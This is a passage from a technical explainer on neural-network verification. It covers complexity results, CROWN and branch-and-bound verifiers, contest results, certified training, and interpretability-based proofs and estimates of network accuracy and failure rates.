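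**Approximate answers.** Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025) showed in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a ReLU network's maximum to within a constant factor unless P = NP. One reason is that such an algorithm would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, and deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is already NP-hard. Allowing a fixed absolute error does not help either, because the output weights can be scaled up. In the colour problem, multiplying them by a million increases the difference between the two cases from 1 to a million.

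Each satisfying assignment of a formula corresponds to exactly one violating input of the network built from it. If each input bit is set by a fair coin flip, the failure rate is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵛ, where v is the number of variables. Computing that rate exactly is therefore as hard as counting satisfying assignments, which is the standard #P-complete problem and at least as hard as any problem in NP. Sampling avoids this difficulty by estimating the rate, with some error. But with 100 variables, a single satisfying assignment gives a failure rate of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which no feasible number of samples can distinguish from zero.

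Some invariants are hard to verify because the specification itself is hard to check. *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks* (Sirri, 2025) examines networks trained to solve 3-SAT and the guarantee that they never accept an unsatisfiable formula. Even a counterexample is hard to check, because confirming it requires a proof that the accepted formula has no satisfying assignment. This puts the problem one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. An invariant like "never approve an unworkable schedule" could be hard for the same reason.

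Fixing which ReLU units are active reduces verification to a linear program. This doesn't work for sigmoid and tanh, two older alternatives to ReLU, because they contain exponentials. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that exact verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and the question was still open in 2023. The paper also shows that an approximate version of the reachability problem is NP-complete.

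Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use exponentials. In practice they run with rounded numbers and a finite vocabulary, which makes it decidable whether they keep an invariant. If prompts have a maximum length, a violating prompt is a short certificate of the violation. Quantised networks, which store their values as small whole numbers, have short certificates for the same reason. Trying every prompt is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

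If an agent can run programs, exact checking can be infeasible even for a single fixed prompt. Suppose a user tells the agent to run a program, and the invariant is that no file is ever deleted. On a computer with unlimited memory, deciding whether the program ever reaches a delete command is equivalent to the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in general. A real computer has finite memory, so the question can be decided in principle, but there are far too many possible states to search.

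### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be, so theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps times a polynomial in the formula's length.

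In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the running time as 2^(O(n/√log n)) for formulas with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every constant c > 0 the algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Impagliazzo told AFP to expect "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

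Verification remains NP-complete because the translations between problems that establish this still work. The new running time is larger than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The W[1]-hardness results also stand. ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, but they may differ even if ETH is false.

What has lost its support is a set of more precise lower bounds. Froese and colleagues had used ETH to argue that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method:

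- With a fixed number of layers, verification needs at least n^(Ω(d)) steps, meaning n to a power proportional to the number of inputs.
- With a fixed number of inputs, it needs at least n^(Ω(ℓ)) steps, where the power is proportional to the number of layers.
- Computing a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, needs similar times. So does checking whether one zonotope (a shape made by adding line segments) lies inside another, a problem closely related to verifying networks with one hidden layer.

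Encoding formulas as networks also used to imply, under ETH, a lower bound of 2^(Ω(n)) on any verifier's running time, where n is the number of ReLUs. Any of these bounds may still be true, but ETH is no longer a reason to believe them.

Some of the lower bounds that relied on ETH can be rebuilt in a weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε). A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with only 2v + c ReLUs, so under this hypothesis no verifier can handle every network with n ReLUs in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps either, which is nearly as strong as the old bound.

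### A faster 3-SAT algorithm is not a faster verifier

The hardness proof translates formulas into networks, so a fast verifier would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm. Using a fast 3-SAT algorithm for verification requires the reverse translation, from networks into formulas. This translation exists because the problem is in NP, but the formula may have far more variables than the network has ReLUs.

Even a small increase in the number of variables can cancel the gain in running time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of graph problems whose solution must be connected. A natural formula for connectivity uses about n log n variables for n nodes. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent of roughly n√log n, which is worse than the exponent of n for trying every subset of nodes.

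For a network, the formula also has to represent the arithmetic. Strassle shows that the speed-up extends to every problem in NP, with an exponent of about t log log t/√log t, where t is the number of steps needed to guess and check a certificate. The certificate for an ACAS Xu network has only 300 bits, but a checker has to read about 13,000 parameters, so t is at least 13,000. Leaving out the constant and the log log factor, the exponent is then about 3,500, compared with 300 for trying every pattern. The checker also has to solve the linear program, which takes many more steps than reading the parameters and so increases the exponent further.

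According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm can also count a formula's satisfying assignments exactly in subexponential time. Using it to compute a network's exact failure rate would again require a compact formula. Applying the new ideas directly to networks might still produce a faster verifier, and without ETH there is less reason to think this impossible.

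### One trained network

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it puts no lower limit on the time needed to check a particular property of a particular network. Even for a very large network, some properties can be easy to prove.

In the formula encoding, every variable's ReLUs switch between on and off somewhere in the permitted range. In a trained network with a narrow input range, many ReLUs may stay on or stay off across the whole range, and a verifier that establishes this can treat them as linear. It may need to consider the on and off cases separately only for the rest, which are called unstable neurons. If 30 of 300 ReLUs are unstable, at most about a billion on/off patterns remain out of about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

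A function that is easy to check in one form can be hard to check in another. Kaulen and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The rewritten network satisfies the same properties, but they are harder to verify. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how the weights represent the function, so two training runs may produce equally accurate networks that take very different amounts of work to verify.

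The hardness results also apply only to methods that always give a definite answer. A sound verifier can run in polynomial time on every network if it may return "unknown", but if P and NP differ, it must return "unknown" on some of them. The NP-completeness proof doesn't show that these include the networks people train. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues give stronger reason for concern about trained networks, but only for certain simple ones. No comparable theorem is available for ordinary networks, and the practical way to find out how long a proof takes is to run a verifier.

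## Running a network verifier

Most network verifiers use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any allowed input. If the limits on the outputs rule out a violation, the invariant holds. If the limits are too loose to determine whether it holds, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound.

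### A proof by hand

The toy network from the first section computes the absolute value of x when both of its output weights are 1:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the claim is that f(x) never exceeds 1. The claim is true, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation bounds each unit separately. The first unit receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit receives −x, which has the same range, so its output also lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at most 2. That limit is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

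Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. From 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so f is at most 1. From −1 to 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so f is again at most 1. The claim therefore holds over the whole range.

The claim can also be proved without a split by keeping x in the formulas. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, (z + 1)/2. This gives

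max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves f(x) ≤ 1.

### Intervals and linear bounds

For a full network, the first method is interval propagation. If a layer computes z = Wv + b and the entries of v lie between the limits l and u, then

upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

Here W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero, and the next layer starts from the result. The whole calculation takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

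The second method is CROWN, the basis of the contest-winning tool α,β-CROWN. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out how it and its extensions work. To find an upper limit on one output, CROWN goes through these steps:

1. Find limits l and u on the weighted sum z that each ReLU receives, using intervals or CROWN itself on the earlier layers.
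2. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and its output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and its output is 0.
3. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable. Enclose its output between two straight lines, λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where λ is any number from 0 to 1.
4. Start from the output and work backwards. Replace each ReLU with its upper line where its coefficient is positive and its lower line where the coefficient is negative, then write each z in terms of the layer before.
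5. When only the network's inputs remain, the bound is a linear function of them. Its maximum over a box is easy to find, because each input goes to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

The slope λ in step 3 can be chosen freely, and the choice can greatly affect how tight the bound is. In the toy network, slopes λ₁ and λ₂ give the lower bound f(x) ≥ (λ₁ − λ₂)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 guarantee only that f ≥ −1, while equal slopes give the exact bound, f ≥ 0. α-CROWN calls the slopes α and adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early only makes the result looser.

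### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot fix every loose bound. Consider a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Its largest value is 2. Each ReLU receives a sum between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each is (z + 2)/2, and

g ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The upper lines have no adjustable slope, so α-CROWN also gets 3. A linear program gets 3 too, even with all the available constraints on each ReLU's output, which must be at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. These constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex shape containing the ReLU's graph over that range. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the two triangles allow both units to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1.

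Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A method that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot do better than this linear program if it starts from the same bounds on each z, however long it runs. To get past the barrier, a verifier must either add constraints that link several units or split the problem into cases. In the example, the constraint that the two outputs add up to at most 2 would be enough. The α,β-CROWN team has built methods that search for such constraints, known as cutting planes, and uses them alongside splitting.

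### Branch and bound

Proving g ≤ 2 takes two splits. If the first unit is off, it contributes nothing, and the second unit's upper line gives g ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2. If the first unit is on, it contributes exactly x₁ + x₂, but the upper bound on g still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier splits this case on the second unit. With both units on, g = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With only the first on, g = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The verifier has now proved every case by computing five bounds, including the one for the original problem.

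Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the general procedure in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier keeps a queue of unsettled cases. It takes one, bounds the network's output there, and drops the case if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the case on an unstable neuron and queues two new cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. If the queue empties, the property holds. If a case has every neuron fixed and still allows a violation, the violation is real, because the network is linear there and needs no relaxation. Most tools also run a gradient attack at the start, since finding a counterexample early makes the search unnecessary.

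After a split on a neuron, each case covers only part of the input box, but step 5 of CROWN still maximises over the whole box, which can make the bound too loose. Suppose the case is x ≤ 0 and the linear bound is f ≤ x. Over the whole box from −1 to 1, this gives f ≤ 1, although the case contains no positive x. Since −x is never negative in this case, adding β(−x) to the right-hand side for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid, and β = 1 lowers it to f ≤ 0. β-CROWN gives each split its own multiplier β and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, this avoids solving a linear program for every case, and a graphics card (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once.

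Ren and colleagues measured the size of the trees of cases that α,β-CROWN produces when it verifies five small image networks. The size ranged from 163 for one network to 2,535 for another. A split usually tightened the bound or left it unchanged, but sometimes loosened it, because the verifier optimises the slopes afresh for each case. Their method, BMiner, uses this regularity to fix several neurons in one step, and backtracks if it has gone further than necessary. On 500 problems, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at most. These savings are useful, but a single extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

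### What makes a run expensive

The 30 unstable neurons in the earlier example could produce up to about a billion cases, and 40 could produce up to about a trillion. Ren and colleagues measured trees that were far smaller.

As in the first example, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Cutting each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into ten slices gives 10⁵ cells, which is manageable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same cut gives 10³⁰⁷² cells. Verifiers therefore usually split inputs only when there are few of them.

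A specification can sometimes reduce the number of inputs that vary. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. For each position on the road they rendered one image in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and considered every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

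A single number, s, determines how all the pixels change. The largest network had 101,888 ReLUs, about 340 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet bounding the steering at 133 positions took only minutes on one GPU. Ghalan and colleagues compare this with the 10¹³³ combinations needed to test ten strengths at every position. That comparison seems to overstate the proof's advantage, since the proof treats each image separately and 1,330 test runs would cover the same strengths that way. The main advantage of the proof is that it leaves no gaps between strengths. In one case, the worst steering error occurred at an intermediate strength, which a test of the two end images would have missed. However, an equal blend of a clear image and a foggy one may not look like light fog.

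**Perturbation size.** Larger perturbations widen the range of inputs to each ReLU, which loosens the bounds and makes more neurons unstable. When the range is −r to r, the ReLU's upper line is r/2 too high at zero. Some large networks appear in verification results only because the permitted change is tiny. For instance, the contest's MetaRoom benchmark has image networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its camera movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

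Bounds get looser with depth because the verifier computes each layer's bounds from the already loose bounds of the layer before. Ghalan and colleagues found that, for the same number of neurons, adding depth instead of width made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

### Memory

A verifier needs memory for the network's weights and for its own calculations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin studied whether spreading the work over two GPUs would help, with two techniques that developers already use to train large models.

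Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound calculations between the GPUs. On a network with one very wide layer, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But the researchers replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with plain intervals to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. The bounds stayed sound but became much looser in deeper networks. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, the bounds loosened by up to 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six, which makes them useless for most purposes.

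The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles a matrix only when a layer uses it. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks when the verifier ran CROWN without splitting.

Sharding the weights barely changed peak memory with branch and bound, because α,β-CROWN stores a separate set of slopes for every case it is working on. For a digit network with 1.5 MB of weights, bounding 4,096 cases at once took about 1.5 GB, nearly all of it for slopes. Sharding changed the peak from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs. Until someone does, the simplest remedy is to process fewer cases at a time. With 512 cases, the same network needed 212 MB, but smaller batches take more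 rounds to get through the queue.

### What the contest tools can solve

The annual verification contest gives the best overview of what these methods achieve. Anyone can propose a benchmark, a set of networks and specifications with a time limit for each problem. The limits for one benchmark normally total at most six hours. Each team chooses one of three equally priced rented machines. Two have a GPU, with 16 or 24 GB of memory, and the third has 64 processor cores and no GPU. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

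Seven tools completed the 2025 contest, which had 16 benchmarks and 2,699 problems in its main track. The July 2026 contest had 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. These are the results for the six tools that placed highest in 2026:

| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Solved 2025 | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
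| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems in 2025 and 94% in 2026, but the set of benchmarks changed, so this does not mean that verifiers got worse. On the benchmark of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes, it went from 129 of 200 problems to 160. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also cost it nearly all its missing points in 2025, because NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the contest with a small tolerance, they marked 19 of those answers as wrong, and α,β-CROWN's score rose to the full 1,600.

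Progress since 2017 is clearest on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues needed almost 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks, an average of more than two and a half hours per network. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including property 1 on all 45 networks, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Better hardware accounts for part of the difference.

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on 16 benchmarks from the main and extended tracks, ordered roughly by network size. "Inputs" is the number of inputs that can vary.

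| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (control) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Collins (component life) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Relusplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | 151 | 20 | 49 |
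| CORA (small pictures) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Malware detection | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
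| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on the benchmarks with at most 308 varying inputs, even though some of those networks have tens of millions of parameters. An instance also counts as solved when the tool finds a violation. On safeNLP, 60% of the boxes contained a point that the network misclassified, and on the traffic-sign networks the tool found 43 violations and proved no instance safe.

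The 2026 results also indicate how much simple bounds can prove without branch and bound. SuperSimple, the minimal tool that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The total of 544 understates what simple bounds achieve on typical problems, because the proposers of several image benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove.

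### Training a network to be provable

A developer can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training examples. Certified training also uses interval propagation to bound the worst error anywhere in a box around each example, and reduces that bound. The resulting weights give tighter bounds, so a verifier has less splitting to do.

Training only on the interval bound tends to reduce accuracy a great deal. A more recent method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the worst error that an attack finds in the box and the interval bound. The first usually underestimates the true worst error, and the second usually overestimates it. Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six image networks for the 2026 contest, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is the share of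 pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Pictures and permitted change per number | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
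| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way have long exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks with certified training score roughly ten percentage points lower when trained for changes of up to 2/255, which are barely visible, and nearly forty points lower for 8/255. Differences in architecture may explain some of this gap, but most of it is probably due to certified training. At 8/255, the verifier can certify only about a third of the images.

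The CIFAR-10 networks trained for larger changes caused fewer timeouts, even though their boxes are four times as wide in every direction. Training for large changes seems to make a network so easy to bound that the verifier can quickly prove or disprove robustness for most pictures.

Proofs can still take too long after certified training. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 pictures, which at 1,000 seconds each comes to almost 35 days of machine time. These timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy 5.7 points below the standard one, but 14.3% of its pictures remain undecided. If enough of those are safe, the wide network is the more robust of the two. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems selected from these networks, Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20. The selection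 deliberately included hard problems.

### How far this is from a language model

In the 2025 table, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGGNet16, an image network with 138 million parameters. It solved only 125 of 200 for two much smaller vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters each and use the same basic architecture as language models.

The choice of problems is part of the explanation. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. The transformer properties allow all 3,072 input numbers to change by up to 1/255, and the proposers had removed every picture that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. The time limits were also longer for VGGNet16, averaging 20 minutes per problem in the 2026 contest, compared with 100 seconds for the transformer problems.

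How transformers work explains the rest. VGGNet16 consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximums, so once a verifier has split the problem into enough cases, the network is exactly linear in each. A transformer's attention mechanism also multiplies input-dependent numbers together. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest convex relaxation of the product xy allows any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. Halving the range of x halves the maximum error but never removes it, whereas splitting a ReLU into its two cases makes it exact. Attention also uses exponentials and division, which need relaxations of their own.

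The transformers in the contest are simplified to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with one that is linear after training. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Each network accounts for 100 of the 200 problems, so each must have at least 25 of the 125 proofs. The largest transformer that the results clearly show to have a useful proved property therefore has about 76,000 parameters. The property is that its answer does not change when every number in a particular small picture shifts by up to 1/255.

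The true record may be higher. The cGAN benchmark has only five varying inputs and includes networks of up to 68 million parameters, one of them a vision transformer, but the published scores do not show which networks the nine proofs cover. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by the NeuralSAT team on ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

A language model with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times as large as the contest's transformers. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take 2 TB, more than 80 times the memory of the contest's largest GPU. The verifier also needs memory to store slopes. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's test on one of the small transformers, it needed about 1 GB for a network with 0.3 MB of weights.

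The properties would also be harder to prove. Changing a word in a prompt replaces one list of numbers with a very different one, so a box that contains both words is far wider than 1/255 in each direction. A language model also runs once for each token it generates, so a property of a 1,000-token answer involves 1,000 runs of the network. The contest's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids these difficulties by leaving its transformer, Sentence-BERT, outside the proof.

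## Using knowledge of the network's internals

A network verifier applies the same rules to every network. Someone who knows how a particular network computes its answers may be able to skip most of the verifier's work. One research group has tried this by writing short proofs about a network's accuracy, and another, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), by estimating average outputs and failure rates without running the network on random inputs. So far both have succeeded only with networks much simpler than the ones people use.

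### Proving that a network picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random starting weights to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. On average, the networks get 99.92% of inputs right and about 13,000 wrong. The invariant "always return the largest number" is therefore false for at least some of the networks, and Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy instead.

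Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Here, the transformer's single attention layer combines information from the four positions. It gives each number an attention weight that grows about 3.4-fold with every step up in value. Each number then raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its attention weight, so even one 50 beats three 49s, by about 3.4 to 3. Gross and colleagues worked this out on one network and confirmed it with measurements on all 151.

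Each of their proofs has two parts. A program calculates a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. They use knowledge of the network's algorithm to design the program. If that knowledge is wrong, the number may be too low to be useful, but it still won't exceed the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

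Checking every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion). A "cubic" proof, whose cost grows with the cube of the number of possible values, takes about 2²⁵ (34 million). It saves work as follows:

1. For each pair of numbers, calculate once how much weight the network gives to one when the other is in last place. For each number, calculate how it changes the score of every answer. The program can then look these values up instead of running the network.
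2. Take an input with largest number m, last number q and two others, a and b. A wrong answer loses to m if S(a, b) = g(m) + g(q) + g(a) + g(b) is negative. Each term is a number's attention weight times the amount by which it favours the wrong answer over m.
3. This sum is the average of two simpler ones: S(a, b) = ½S(a, a) + ½S(b, b). If both of those are negative, so is S(a, b).
4. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different values: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ such combinations, or 262,144.
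5. The order of the numbers has a slight effect on the network, so the program assumes the least favourable order. It then counts the inputs whose simpler versions all pass.

The total falls by a factor of about 4 million. Checking fewer combinations accounts for only a factor of 64, so most of the reduction comes from looking values up.

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%. If S(a, a) is positive, the program can't count any input that combines that a with the same m and q, although the network may get most of those inputs right. Shorter proofs guarantee less:

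| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention, crude limit on the remainder | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct path, crude limit on the remainder | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

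The last column shows Gross and colleagues' measure of how much the explanation leaves unexplained. When every input is checked, the measure is 64⁴ inputs times 64 answer scores. In general, the shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three values, so it has to replace at least one of them with a worst case. Suppose it needs the maximum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Adding the maximum of f to the maximum of g is quick, but the two maximums may occur at different values of y. The averaging trick moves the average of f over x into the second term and takes a separate worst case only for the difference from that average. This doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

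The cubic proof limits the failure rate to at most 4.7%. For a network this small, ordinary testing is a much easier way to get a similar limit, since 64 tests without a failure support the same figure at 95% confidence. The proof, however, makes the limit certain, and it scales far better than checking every input. With inputs of ten numbers instead of four, checking every input would take about 170 billion times as many operations, while the cubic proof would take about six times as many.

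### Why unexplained noise ruins the bound

The direct path in the table's last row carries the last number past the attention layer and has almost no effect on the answers. But when Gross and colleagues replaced it with a simplified version and put only a crude limit on what was left over, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. By comparison, a network that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time.

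The crude limit is the remainder's largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Using this limit means assuming that the remainder stretches every input by that maximum amount. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case assumptions compound when noise passes through several components and its parts combine in unknown ways.

A calculation with random matrices shows how quickly this happens. A large random matrix, scaled to leave the length of a typical vector unchanged, still doubles the length of a vector in its worst direction. For a chain of 20 such matrices, a proof that uses only this fact has to allow for growth by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The true worst case for the whole chain is only about 7.5, because the output of one matrix rarely points in the worst direction of the next. But finding that figure requires multiplying the matrices,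 which is the kind of work a short proof is supposed to avoid. A deep network also has non-linear steps between the matrices, so there is no single product to calculate.

Bound propagation gives looser bounds in deeper networks for much the same reason. Better understanding helps only if it also accounts for the remainder. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, but they found this in a one-layer network without ReLUs.

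The team needed expert labour to analyse only one network, and they used the resulting 102 proof strategies on all 151. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks with inputs of other lengths. All of these networks had the same architecture and had learned the same task, though, and the expert analysis would have to be redone for a new task.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC gives up the guarantee and aims for a good estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply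 the results, using about 3 million runs in total.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If two of them always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher, and estimating each condition separately would not reveal this. The estimate is therefore not a proof, and it has no confidence level unless someone separately justifies the independence assumption.

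ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that knowledge of a network's structure always allows an estimate at least as good as one from sampling. For every architecture, there should be an estimation algorithm that takes the network's weights, an explanation of their structure, a question about the network and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be at most proportional in length to the weights. The algorithm must meet two numerical conditions:

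running time ≤ constant × (time for one run of the network) / ε²

average squared error ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

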